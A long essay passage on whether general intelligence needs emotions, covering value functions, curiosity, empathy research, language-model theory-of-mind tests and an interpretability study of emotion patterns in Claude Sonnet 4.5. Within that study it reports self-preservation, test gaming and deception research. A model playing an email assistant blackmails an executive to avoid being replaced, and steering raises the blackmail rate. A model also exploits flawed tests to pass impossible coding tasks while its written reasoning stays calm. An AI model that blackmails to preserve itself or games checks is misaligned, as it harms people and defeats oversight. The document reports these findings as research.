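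He doesn't claim that a value function is strictly necessary. Later in the interview, he says an agent could do everything without one that it could do with one, "just more slowly". Slowness can matter a great deal, because an agent that learns only from final outcomes would have to fall off a cliff to learn to avoid it, and the fall could kill it. But software can often make thousands of attempts safely. DeepSeek's researchers trained the reasoning model R1 without a separate value function. They had the model answer each question several times and compared each answer's score with the group's average, and the model became very good at mathematics and programming.

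R1 may still have some kind of value function. When a model writes "wait" and abandons a line of argument, some process inside it is presumably evaluating its progress. Sutskever accepts that such evaluation could arise implicitly when a model learns to predict text, though he isn't sure that it does. So R1's success shows that engineers don't have to build a value function as a separate part, but it doesn't show that a reasoner can manage without one.

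The case of the brain-damaged man adds little to the argument. Sutskever was recalling something he had read, and he wasn't sure whether a stroke or an accident had caused the damage. He said the man felt no emotion at all, which isn't true of Elliot, the patient he probably had in mind. Sloman also points out that damage can impair both emotion and intelligence because they rely on the same mechanism, even if neither needs the other. Minsky suggests that the usual explanation might be backwards, and that Elliot's emotions shrank because he could no longer make decisions.

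Without the patient, Sutskever still has a good argument that value functions help agents learn, because that depends on the mathematics of delayed rewards, but he has much less reason to identify them with emotions. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that an emotion carries more information than a single number. Fear and anger might both correspond to a value of −5, but fear prepares a person to run and anger prepares them to fight. Mowshowitz doubts that a sufficiently aware mind would need emotions for anything except signalling them to others. He adds that a person who relied on emotions for information would be in serious trouble after losing them, and that a mind without boredom would need something else to make it explore.

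### Curiosity without the feeling

Yudkowsky and Soares give a general reply to arguments of this kind in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a 2025 online supplement to their book. They accept that any effective mind has to investigate things it doesn't understand. But curious people also enjoy finding things out, approve of enjoying it, and may even feel kinship with a raccoon that is fiddling with a sealed container. They argue that these reactions are just the human way of getting the investigating done, and that a different mind could decide when to investigate by calculating the value of information.

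Suppose an agent can take a sure 5 or a gamble with an even chance of 10 or 0. Both options are worth 5 on average. Now someone offers to reveal the result of the gamble before the agent decides. Half the time the result will be 10, and the agent will gamble. The other half it will be 0, and the agent will take the sure 5. Its expected payoff is now 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. That is 2.5 more than before, so the agent should give up anything less than 2.5 to get the information. An agent that does this calculation will seek out information even if it doesn't enjoy doing so.

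Boredom has a counterpart too, which decision theorists call the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 5. A second lever has a one-in-five chance of being a good one that always gives 10, and otherwise it gives nothing. Trying the second lever once loses the agent 3 on average, because it gives up 5 for an expected 2. But if the lever turns out to be good, the agent gains an extra 5 on every later pull. Since the chance of that is one in five, the expected gain is 1 per later pull. With three pulls left, the agent should stick with the first lever. With four it makes no difference, and with a hundred it should try the second. An agent that follows this rule will try new things when it has enough time left to benefit from them and stop when it doesn't.

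Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It spends its first million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible kind, then turns all the other galaxies into the tastiest kind of cheesecake and eats it until the end of time. A person would find this unbearably dull, but the agent isn't making a mistake, because variety was never one of its goals.

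People often can't say what information is worth, and someone who digs up an odd-looking patch of ground out of curiosity may find treasure that no calculation would have led her to expect. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind without human curiosity could make such discoveries too. They say human instincts about what to investigate come from our ancestors' experience, which left people very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom but only slightly curious about a patch of discoloured soil. Another mind could notice that odd things sometimes turn out to matter, and adopt a policy of always checking squawks and digging up odd patches when digging takes little effort. It could also revise the policy faster than evolution can. They add that human curiosity is poorly suited to science, because people enjoy stories about Thor and get bored by the mathematics of lightning.

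Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a mind with a good policy for deciding what to investigate wouldn't choose to acquire curiosity. They compare it to taking a pill that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. You open car doors to get somewhere, and the pill might only get you hooked on opening and closing them. This argument is convincing for a mind that can already judge accurately what is worth investigating and that assesses any change by its present goals. But AI systems acquire many of their tendencies in training, before they can choose anything. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that an AI rewarded for exploring might develop its own instincts about information, though these would probably not look much like human curiosity.

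That concession matters because a functional emotion doesn't have to resemble a human one. An alien drive that directed an agent's attention to novel things, kept it there and changed what the agent learned would do most of what an emotion does. So Yudkowsky and Soares have a strong case that an intelligent mind doesn't need human curiosity, but their argument leaves open whether every such mind would have some functional emotion.

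### Does the chess engine prove the point?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a mind that works without happiness or sadness is Stockfish, a chess program. It plays better than any human, and nobody had to give it a sense of pleasure and pain. They add that human players would probably play worse if they became attached to their pawns.

The example shows that good decisions don't always require feelings like ours, but it is consistent with Sutskever's view because Stockfish has a value function. The program searches through possible moves and scores how good each resulting position is. Losing a queen lowers the score long before checkmate, as in Sutskever's own chess example. In timed games, Stockfish also manages its limited time by searching for longer when its evaluation drops, which we might call worry in a human player.

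But chess is an unusually convenient task. Stockfish has one goal and never has to decide whether to pursue another. The rules define all its options, often around thirty or forty moves. It has complete information about the board, nothing but the clock changes while it calculates, and nothing outside the game can require its attention. Simon argued that emotion was necessary because real life is not like this. A person planning a meal may smell smoke, remember a promise or realise that she isn't hungry, and she has no complete list of things she could do next.

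Open-ended tasks also make it slow to calculate how useful a piece of information would be, and the agent could spend that time on something else. It could first estimate whether the calculation was worth doing, but this estimate would take time too, and so on. At some point the agent has to rely on a rule that it follows without further calculation, such as "look towards loud noises". So a limited agent can't reason out everything it does on the spot, however clever it is, which is the best general argument for something like emotion.

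Yudkowsky and Soares could accept it. The policy of always checking squawks is such a rule, and a mind could adopt it deliberately, follow it automatically and revise it later. They say they don't expect the first superintelligence to run purely on prediction and planning, and that they describe such a mind mainly to show that the human design isn't the only one. Stockfish therefore supports their case that an agent doesn't need human-style feelings, but is weak evidence that a general agent could do without fast, automatic evaluations.

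### How much of the dispute is about words?

Much of the disagreement is about what "emotion" means. Simon, Sutskever, and Yudkowsky and Soares all agree that a capable agent has to evaluate its situation, and none of the writers discussed here denies that it must respond to emergencies. Some of them use the word "emotion" for the machinery that does these things, and others don't. Sloman argues that whether intelligence needs emotion depends on the definition. If "emotion" covers all goals and preferences, then intelligence trivially needs it, because an agent without preferences has no reason to do one thing rather than another. If "emotion" means a state in which one process disrupts another, as when someone is too upset to think, then intelligence doesn't require it and may suffer from it.

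The same problem arises with value functions, which estimate how well things are going for an agent. If having one counts as having emotions, then Stockfish has emotions, and the claim that intelligence requires them becomes nearly trivial, because any agent that learns from delayed rewards will do better with such an estimate. If it doesn't count, nobody has yet shown that a capable agent needs anything closer to emotion than a value function.

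By the functional definition, a value function is at best a partial case of emotion. It evaluates the situation and changes learning and action. It also has some of the features that Baciadonna and colleagues use to distinguish emotions from reflexes, since its output can be positive or negative, vary in strength and carry over to similar situations. But a bare value function computes a new number for each situation, so it has nothing like the fruit fly's lingering agitation.

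This suggests the more substantive claim that every generally intelligent agent with limited computing power needs states that outlast their causes and change attention, learning and action together. A plausible reason is that such states save computation. An animal that has just seen a wolf can stay alert for an hour instead of estimating the danger afresh at every rustle in the grass. A critic could reply that separate mechanisms for attention, learning and action would work just as well without a common state.

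Engineers could test this by building two agents with the same training and computing power, giving only one of them a shared, lasting state of this kind, and comparing them on many unrelated tasks. The existing experiments are much narrower. Li and colleagues describe a robot that shows "anxiety-like" caution as its battery runs down, but a rule for saving energy would have the same effect. They also report that a memory system that grouped its records by emotion as well as by meaning was more accurate than a version without emotion, scoring 51.1% against 46.1% on one dataset and 89.3% against 80.0% on another. Both datasets consist of people expressing emotions, so tracking emotion would probably help. A similar gain in planning a journey or repairing a pump would be stronger evidence.

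Even consistent gains would only show that such states are useful. Showing that they are necessary would require an argument that covers every possible design, which is very hard to produce. A single generally intelligent agent without them would show that they are unnecessary, though someone would have to look inside the agent to check that they were absent. Stockfish probably lacks them, but it can only play chess. Language models can do far more, but researchers have found emotion representations inside them, so they aren't a clear counterexample.

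## Can a mind understand feelings without having them?

Dealing with people requires some understanding of what they feel, so a mind without emotions would struggle to do it if it couldn't understand theirs. Whether it could understand them depends on how one mind predicts another, and philosophers and psychologists have long debated two explanations of that.

One way to understand another person's feelings is simulation, which means using yourself as the model. You imagine being in their position, let your own mind react, and attribute the reaction to them. The other way is to reason from a theory. For example, if you know that people become sad when they lose something they love, and that sad people avoid parties, you can infer that Tom, whose dog died this morning, probably won't come to the party tonight. Reasoning from a theory doesn't require being similar to the thing you predict,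 which is why an engineer can use it to predict how a bridge will behave.

In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about two travellers who share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after their separate flights were due to leave. One man's flight left on time, while the other's was delayed and left five minutes before he arrived. Asked who would be more upset, 96% chose the second man. The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought it unlikely that all these people knew a psychological law about near misses, and more likely that they imagined being each man in turn. His opponents can reply that "near misses hurt more" is the sort of rule people learn by the age of ten, and the answers alone don't show whether people used such a rule or their imagination.

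The difference matters here because simulating another person's feelings requires emotions of one's own. A mind with no emotions could learn the rule about near misses, but it couldn't imagine missing the plane and notice how annoyed it felt.

### Empathic inference

Yudkowsky thinks people rely on simulation because they have no alternative. *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008) points out that the human brain is so complicated that nobody understands it well enough to build one. Understanding something equally complicated that wasn't like you would take lifetimes of scientific work. Yet you can guess in a second why your sister slammed the door, because you configure your own brain to imitate hers, with a "shadow" of her anger and her beliefs in place of your own. He calls this empathic inference, and it doesn't require you to be angry yourself or to sympathise with her.

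The method works because the minds our ancestors had to model in detail were all human. It should fail for a mind that has emotions you have never felt, or lacks ones that you would feel. Yudkowsky compares this to telling people to picture four-dimensional space, which they can't do because their visual system doesn't reconfigure itself that way. Similarly, an alien with no sense of humour could watch a Marx Brothers film without understanding why anyone would want to watch it.

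People also get no warning when empathic inference fails. The artists who drew alien invaders carrying off girls in torn dresses found the girls attractive and treated this as a fact about the girls, without reasoning about alien biology. People make the same mistake on a smaller scale with other humans. In 2003 Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym about hikers lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised, and were presumably thirsty, were more likely to say that thirst would bother the hikers most.

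Yudkowsky gives natural selection as an example of a powerful process that works nothing like us. It builds complex machines and has no emotions. Biologists understood it better once they stopped asking what they would do in evolution's place and used mathematics and experiments. So theory can succeed where simulation can't, though in that case it took many people a long time. A mind without emotions would have to study us as biologists study evolution. How long that would take depends on how fast it learns and how much evidence it has, and people have written an enormous amount about their feelings.

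### People who lack one feeling

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, never feel physical pain, so they have to understand it in others without having felt it. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 of them. When the patients read about painful accidents, or watched videos of accidents without seeing or hearing anyone's reaction, they rated the pain lower than other people did, and their ratings varied more. But when they saw the faces of people in pain, they judged the pain about as well as anybody else. They had learned what pain looks like, but they couldn't draw on their own experience, as most people can, to work out how much a particular injury would hurt.

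A woman known as S.M. shows almost no fear of snakes, spiders or haunted houses, but she can recognise fear in other people's faces. A rare disease destroyed her amygdala, a region deep in each side of the brain. In 1994 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported that she was very poor at recognising fear in faces. This seemed to be even better evidence for simulation, the idea that people recognise an emotion by partly reproducing it. In 2005, however, they found that she had difficulty because she wasn't looking at people's eyes, which carry most of the information about fear. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally, although she hadn't become any more fearful herself.

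Both cases show that a person can learn to recognise a feeling from its outward signs without having the feeling, and that gaps in recognition appear where there are no such signs. But neither case involves a person without emotions. Danziger's patients know other kinds of distress, and S.M. has panicked when breathing air high in carbon dioxide.

### A model human inside the machine

In *Can a System Be Intelligent if It Never Gives a Damn?*, Edelson (1986) asked whether a system without motives and emotions could have every kind of cognitive ability. He focused on understanding motives and emotions, which seems the hardest ability for such a system to have.

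1. People understand one another's emotions partly by using themselves as models.
2. A system that did this as well as we do would need a great deal of knowledge about emotions, and would probably contain a model human.
3. The model human would have emotions.
4. Those emotions need not show directly in the behaviour of the system that contains it.
5. So the system itself need not have emotions.

Edelson adds that this is a relief, because we might prefer that a mind didn't have the feelings it understands. For comparison, when a laptop runs a program that imitates an old games console, the imitation console can crash, and the laptop will report the crash and keep running.

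The second step is open to doubt, as Edelson acknowledges by writing "probably". An insurance company can predict how many young drivers will crash next year without modelling any of them, and a system might predict anger just as well from statistics about angry people. Predicting the feelings of an unusual person in an unusual situation would be harder without modelling how that person's fears, hopes and beliefs affect one another. The more of this detail a model includes, the more it has states that play the same role in the modelled person as fear plays in a real one.

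A system that contains an emotional part may not itself have emotions. On the functional definition, an emotion belongs to the whole system only if it changes the whole system's attention, learning and action. We say that a person is in pain, even though only part of the brain produces the pain, and that pain can make the hand let go of a hot pan. Edelson's model human, however, affects the larger system only by supplying predictions. So his design as a whole is emotionless in the sense that matters for how it behaves, though part of it has emotions. If the model human could also feel, running it would raise a further moral problem.

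### Is a mind that has never hurt ignorant?

The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, thinks that such a system would be missing knowledge and would therefore be less than fully intelligent. Part of his view, that intelligence includes the ability to read other minds, is uncontroversial. In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, a talk from about 2011, he complains that IQ tests are "mind-blind" because they ignore this ability. He calls an artificial general intelligence that couldn't treat others as having beliefs and desires a "crippled intelligence". A system like Edelson's could treat others that way.

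Pearce makes a stronger claim in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012). He distinguishes a mind's formal properties, such as the causes and effects of its states, from its subjective properties, meaning what it is like to be in those states. A machine could represent all the formal properties of your toothache and none of the subjective ones. He considers this "an epistemic limitation", a failure to grasp an objective feature of the world. He thinks ordinary people have this limitation too, since nobody has direct access to another person's experience. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia come closest, as they can feel a stab of pain in their own finger when they see someone else cut theirs.

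In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his online posts, Pearce says that understanding is richer than modelling and prediction. To understand a bat, you would have to know what echolocation is like. He also argues that some people who believe they understand suffering are mistaken. If surgeons stimulated the right part of your brain, he says, everything would seem funny, even your own child drowning. You would know all the facts about the drowning and still misrepresent it. He argues that agony is inherently disturbing, so a mind that represents it without being disturbed has left something out.

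Yudkowsky answered Pearce in a 2013 exchange on LessWrong, using an imaginary machine that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible. In his view, knowing something means being able to narrow down which possible state the world is in. The machine could predict everything you would do, including how loudly you would scream, how much you would pay to make the pain stop, and why you would write philosophy papers about how indescribable it was. Yudkowsky argued that if Pearce insists the machine still doesn't understand pain because it has never felt any, then by the same standard Pearce doesn't understand a conscious paperclip-maker unless he feels the overwhelming appeal of paperclips. Pearce replied that people might need an extra piece of brain to appreciate that appeal. He admitted to "floundering" over how a mind with both kinds of value would choose between them.

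Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist, was born without colour vision. He knew the physics of light and the physiology of the eye's receptors, but he wrote that none of this helped him understand the true nature of colours. If he was right, Pearce has a point, because there was something about colour that Nordby didn't know. Still, this didn't stop him from doing research on vision. It would have mattered if he had to pick out ripe tomatoes by eye, but an instrument that measures wavelengths would have solved that problem.

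General intelligence depends on what a being can achieve, so missing an experience reduces it only where the experience supplies information that the being can't get in another way. The patients who underestimated the pain of accidents were in that position. Yudkowsky's machine, by stipulation, is not, although he hasn't shown that anyone could build a machine that predicts people so well. Pearce's argument works better against the idea that such a machine would know everything. (He also holds that a mind with full understanding would have to care, which is a separate claim.)

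### Psychopathy and autism

Psychologists often cite two groups as evidence that a person can have cognitive empathy without affective empathy, or the reverse. People with psychopathy are callous and manipulative and have shallow emotions, and the usual account is that they know what others feel but don't care. Autistic people are said to struggle to work out what others think but to care about them as much as anyone else does.

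There is good evidence that psychopathic people can understand what others mean yet react less to their distress. In 1996 James Blair and colleagues asked 25 psychopathic prisoners to explain why characters in short stories said things that weren't literally true, and they did as well as other prisoners. The following year, Blair's team showed pictures to 18 psychopathic men and 18 others while measuring how much they sweated. The psychopathic men reacted normally to threatening pictures, such as a pointed gun, but less than the others to pictures of people in distress.

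The evidence about autism began with a 1985 experiment by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, which tested whether children understand that someone can hold a false belief. The children watched a doll called Sally put a marble in her basket and go out. Another doll, Anne, then moved the marble to a box, and the children were asked where Sally would look for it when she came back. To answer correctly, a child has to consider where Sally thinks the marble is rather than where it is. Sixteen of 20 autistic children got it wrong, while 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, whose general ability was lower, got it right.

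In 2010 Alice Jones and colleagues compared the two conditions directly in 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less concern for victims of aggression than other boys did, but had no trouble taking another person's perspective. Autistic boys had trouble taking another person's perspective but reported ordinary concern for victims. This is the clearest evidence that understanding other people and caring about them are separate, although the boys reported their own concern, and a boy who wants to seem tough might say he doesn't care.

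Both halves of the contrast are too simple. A 2012 review by Amy Dawel and colleagues pooled 26 studies and found that people with psychopathy were somewhat worse than others at recognising emotions from faces and voices, including happiness as well as fear and sadness. So their knowledge of others' feelings isn't fully intact. In 2018 Lindsay Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers had 106 male prisoners count dots on the walls of a pictured room in which a human figure was facing one wall. Most people are slower to report what they see themselves when the figure sees a different number, as if they took in its view without meaning to. The more psychopathic the prisoner, the less this happened, though he could take the figure's view when asked. (Some psychologists think the figure merely directs attention, as an arrow would.)

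Psychopathy may reduce people's tendency to share others' feelings, known as affective empathy, more than their ability to do so. In a 2013 study, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders while the men watched videos of one hand stroking, hitting or pushing away another. Regions that are active when a person is touched or hurt responded less in the offenders than in other men, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked the men to try to feel what the people in the videos felt.

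Autistic people's difficulties may also come partly from alexithymia, which is trouble identifying and describing one's own emotions. About half of autistic people have it, compared with about 5% of other people. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues found that the brain's response to a partner's pain was weaker in people with more alexithymia, whether or not they were autistic. This fits the simulation account, because people who have trouble identifying their own reactions would also have trouble using them to understand someone else's.

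The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because people who experience the world differently find each other hard to read. His idea resembles Yudkowsky's point about aliens. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested it in 2020 by having chains of eight people pass on a story. The story lost more detail in mixed chains than in chains of only autistic or only non-autistic people. But they found no such difference in a larger study of 311 people in 2025, which is the best test of Milton's idea so far.

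Understanding other people's feelings and caring about them are therefore partly separate, and someone can do much more of one than the other. But this evidence doesn't extend to a mind with no emotions, because people with psychopathy still get angry, bored and excited. A confidence trickster who has felt greed himself can use that experience to pick his victims.

### How well do AI systems understand people?

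Engineers treat understanding emotions and having them as separate projects. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 298 studies, of which 32% were about detecting people's emotions, 30% about expressing emotion in text, speech or faces, and 25% about what the paper calls affective cognition, which includes giving an agent an internal emotional state that affects its decisions.

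In 2025 Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave five standard tests of emotional intelligence to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. In a typical question, someone's colleague has taken credit for their idea, and the test-taker chooses the response that would work best. The models, which are now old, averaged 81% correct, against 56% for the people in the original validation studies.

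The models may have been trained on some of the questions. Schlegel and her colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of the tests and gave both versions to 467 people. The new tests were as difficult as the originals and differed only slightly in other ways, such as how clear and realistic people found them. Writing a good question with one best answer takes more than remembering old answers. Still, these are multiple-choice questions about typical people in briefly described situations, and someone who can pick the best way to calm an angry colleague on a test may not act that way in a real meeting.

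Results on theory of mind have been less consistent. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4, released in 2023, solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. But that same year, Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such tasks could make its predecessor, GPT-3.5, fail. In one standard task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that Sam believed it was full of chocolate, although she could see the popcorn.

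Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues studied these failures in 2024 and found that models often did better if the story said that Sam could see and recognise the contents. So part of the problem was the models' common sense about transparent bags rather than their reasoning about beliefs.

The mouldy crisps that Hendrycks and colleagues use as a sample question come from SimpleToM, a test that Yuling Gu and colleagues published in 2024. Its questions cover whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and whether her behaviour was reasonable. On questions like these, GPT-4o was right 95.6% of the time about what the person knew, 49.5% about what they would do, and 15.3% about whether their behaviour was reasonable. The last two scores rose to 93.5% and 94.7% when the researchers included the model's answer about what the person knew in the prompt and told it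 to reason step by step about the person's state of mind. Without that help, GPT-4o could work out what the person knew but often didn't use it to answer the other questions, rather like the prisoners with the dots.

Research published in 2025 found similar gaps with harder tests. Melanie Sclar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for stories that are difficult for models, in which people enter and leave rooms, move things and secretly watch one another. On some sets of these stories, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9%. Andrei Lupu, Timon Willi and Jakob Foerster used Decrypto, a game in which teammates exchange hints that an eavesdropper tries to decode. In versions of two classic psychology experiments built into the game, newer reasoning models did worse than older ones. Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued that most tests measure only whether a model can predict someone's behavior,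 and that many models fail to adapt to a partner whose simple habits they have correctly predicted.

These scores are out of date. Several generations of models have come out since, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for theory of mind. But a high score on a published set of questions still doesn't show that a system will apply the same understanding when someone changes the story.

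Persuasion is a practical social skill, and a system can't rely as easily on memorized answers when it has to persuade a real person. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

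Persuasiveness may not be much evidence of emotional understanding, however, because persuading someone with information doesn't require knowing how they feel. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people, published in 2025, Hackenburg's team found that models became more persuasive mainly through extra training and through instructions to include a lot of information in their arguments. Tailoring the message to the individual made little difference. The more persuasive versions also made more false claims.

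These results show that a system can do very well at many tasks that people perform with the help of their emotions. The systems would also have to lack emotions for the results to count as evidence that understanding doesn't require having them.

### Looking inside a language model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The researchers wanted to know whether particular patterns in these activations represented particular emotions.

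They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character has that emotion. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion, starting from the fiftieth token, when the emotion should have become apparent. Finally they subtracted the average for all the emotions:

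$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}$$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation for stories about emotion $e$, and $v_e$, which the researchers call an emotion vector, is what distinguishes that emotion from the rest. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

A pattern found in this way might only reflect the words that occur in sad stories. To check, the researchers used nearly identical messages with different numbers. In one, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. When the dose is 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" pattern is more active in the later layers, even though the user sounds just as cheerful. The pattern seems to respond to what the situation means.

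The researchers next tested the model's preferences by asking it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, which gave 4,032 choices. They used the results to score each activity with Elo, the system that ranks chess players by whom they beat. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" pattern tended to score high, and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low.

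To find out whether the patterns affected the choices, the researchers used a technique called steering, adding an emotion vector to the activations while the model read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect closely matched how strongly each pattern had correlated with preference before steering.

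Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a misconduct test in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace Alex and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs in scenarios like this, while the released model rarely does. According to Goldenberg and Gross's *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), strengthening the model's "desperate" pattern and suppressing its "calm" pattern raised the rate to 72%, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero.

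Other emotions had less obvious effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail. In a second test, the model had to write programs that met impossible requirements, so it could pass only by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Strengthening "desperate" made this cheating more common, and strengthening "calm" made it rarer. In some runs with added desperation, the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical while it cheated, so a reader couldn't have detected the change from its tone.

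Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that they don't imply any subjective experience. Their method identifies patterns by what activates them and what they do, which leaves open whether any experience accompanies them. They expect that the same method would find patterns for hunger or physical soreness, and few people would conclude from a hunger pattern that the model was hungry. The emotion patterns also aren't specific to the model's own role as the assistant. When the model writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and they may go back to tracking the assistant's when the story ends.

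This resembles Edelson's model human, except that the patterns Sonnet 4.5 uses to model other people also influence its own behaviour. Edelson thought a model human's emotions need not affect the behaviour of the system that contains it. According to Anthropic, a model learns to represent emotions because it has to predict text written by people, and an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Later training teaches it to play an assistant, and it uses the same representations for that role.

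### Are these emotions?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross don't think Sonnet 4.5's patterns are emotions. In their view, an emotion interprets a situation flexibly and reorganises how the mind works in response. When a person is frightened, for example, their attention narrows, they decide faster and their body prepares to run, and these changes last as long as the danger does. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Sonnet 4.5's patterns change what it writes, as any other feature of the context would, but don't reorganise anything. Their objection doesn't depend on the model lacking a body or feelings, and they would accept that an AI system had emotions if researchers showed lasting changes in its attention, speed and kinds of response.

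They also object that the patterns are too consistent. Brain-scanning studies haven't found a fixed signature for each human emotion, and the same emotion looks different across people and occasions. To them, a stable "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of the concept of fear. This is the weaker of their objections, because the researchers averaged over more than a thousand stories to get each vector, which would produce a single pattern even if individual cases varied a lot. An artificial system might also perform the functions of fear more uniformly than a brain does.

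Their point about reorganisation is stronger, but they assert some of what needs to be measured. They are right that the structure of the computation is fixed for every token. But how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text varies with the content, so an active "afraid" pattern might narrow the range of text the model draws on. An experiment could test this, and also whether the pattern makes the model deliberate for less time before acting.

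It is harder to say whether the states last. Baciadonna and colleagues count outlasting the trigger as one mark of an emotion, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a persistent emotional state in the model. The patterns reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the current passage. Yet in the programming test, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt and subsided only when the tests passed. This could happen without a lasting state, because the model can compute the pattern again at every step from the record of its failures. This differs from a fly staying agitated after the shadow has gone, but the effect on behaviour might be much the same.

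*When emotion descriptors fail*, an essay on LessWrong, compares Anthropic's study with related work by Wang and colleagues, who traced the components of language models that produce emotional expression. Their work is about how a model comes to sound sad or angry, and it provides less evidence about whether such states guide its decisions.

*Gemotions*, an informal write-up on Hugging Face, describes an attempt to repeat the blackmail experiment with Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google. The model resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with added desperation, 91% with calm subtracted and 82% with calm added. *Gemotions* concludes that this demonstrates a causal influence. All three changes go in the expected direction, but with 100 runs in each condition, even the nine-point gap between the extremes could easily be due to chance. The 86% baseline also left little room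 for an increase. The experiment therefore only weakly supports Anthropic's result.

### What the models can't tell us

Even if one rejects the word "emotion" for these patterns, language models are a poor example of intelligence without emotion, because they learned from text by people who had emotions and constantly wrote about them. Anthropic reports that the emotion patterns come largely from this first stage of training, and that later training mostly changed how they activate. In Sonnet 4.5, for example, later training made "broody" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active. Nobody has a system that became generally intelligent without learning from human writing, which a clean test would need. If such a system then learned to predict people from observation alone, researchers could look inside it for anything resembling an emotion.

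The steering experiments have a different limitation. They show that changing an emotion pattern changes what the model does, but not that the model's abilities depend on the pattern. To test this, researchers would have to remove the emotion patterns and see which abilities suffered. The closest result so far is probably from Kim and colleagues, who suppressed the surprise pattern in a small reasoning model and found that its accuracy at Countdown fell only slightly.

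If the patterns were removed from a model like Sonnet 4.5, its results on Schlegel's tests would be informative but hard to interpret. Its scores would probably fall, because the patterns carry its knowledge of what emotions are. But they also influence its choices, so a lower score wouldn't show whether the model had needed something like emotions or only knowledge of them. Its performance in mathematics or programming would better indicate whether general ability depends on the patterns, because those tasks seldom require knowing how anyone feels.

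## Does intelligence bring concern for others?

Understanding people isn't enough to make a mind care about them, since a confidence trickster can understand his victim perfectly well and still rob him. Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out that it ought to care, though the philosopher David Hume gave the best-known argument that it wouldn't.

### Hume on reason and the passions

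In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason can discover what is true and how to get what we want, but can't make us want anything. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go and get it if he is thirsty, but the belief alone won't move him. Hume called reason "the slave of the passions" and wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He said the same of choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort, so his argument doesn't favour selfishness. He thought people care about one another because of sympathy, a tendency to catch other people's feelings.

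Hume's "passions" include calm ones, such as a steady kindness to children, which cause so little agitation that people mistake them for reason. We would call many of these preferences. An agent could have preferences, and so meet Hume's requirement for action, without any of the lasting states that distinguish fear from a chess program's evaluation of the board. Hume's argument therefore doesn't show that any mind that acts needs emotions.

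### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim about artificial minds. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also points out that a possible combination of intelligence and goals may still be hard to build.

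Hume's view supports the thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, motivate people by themselves, an agent could be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such a belief, or could have a stronger desire that overrides it.

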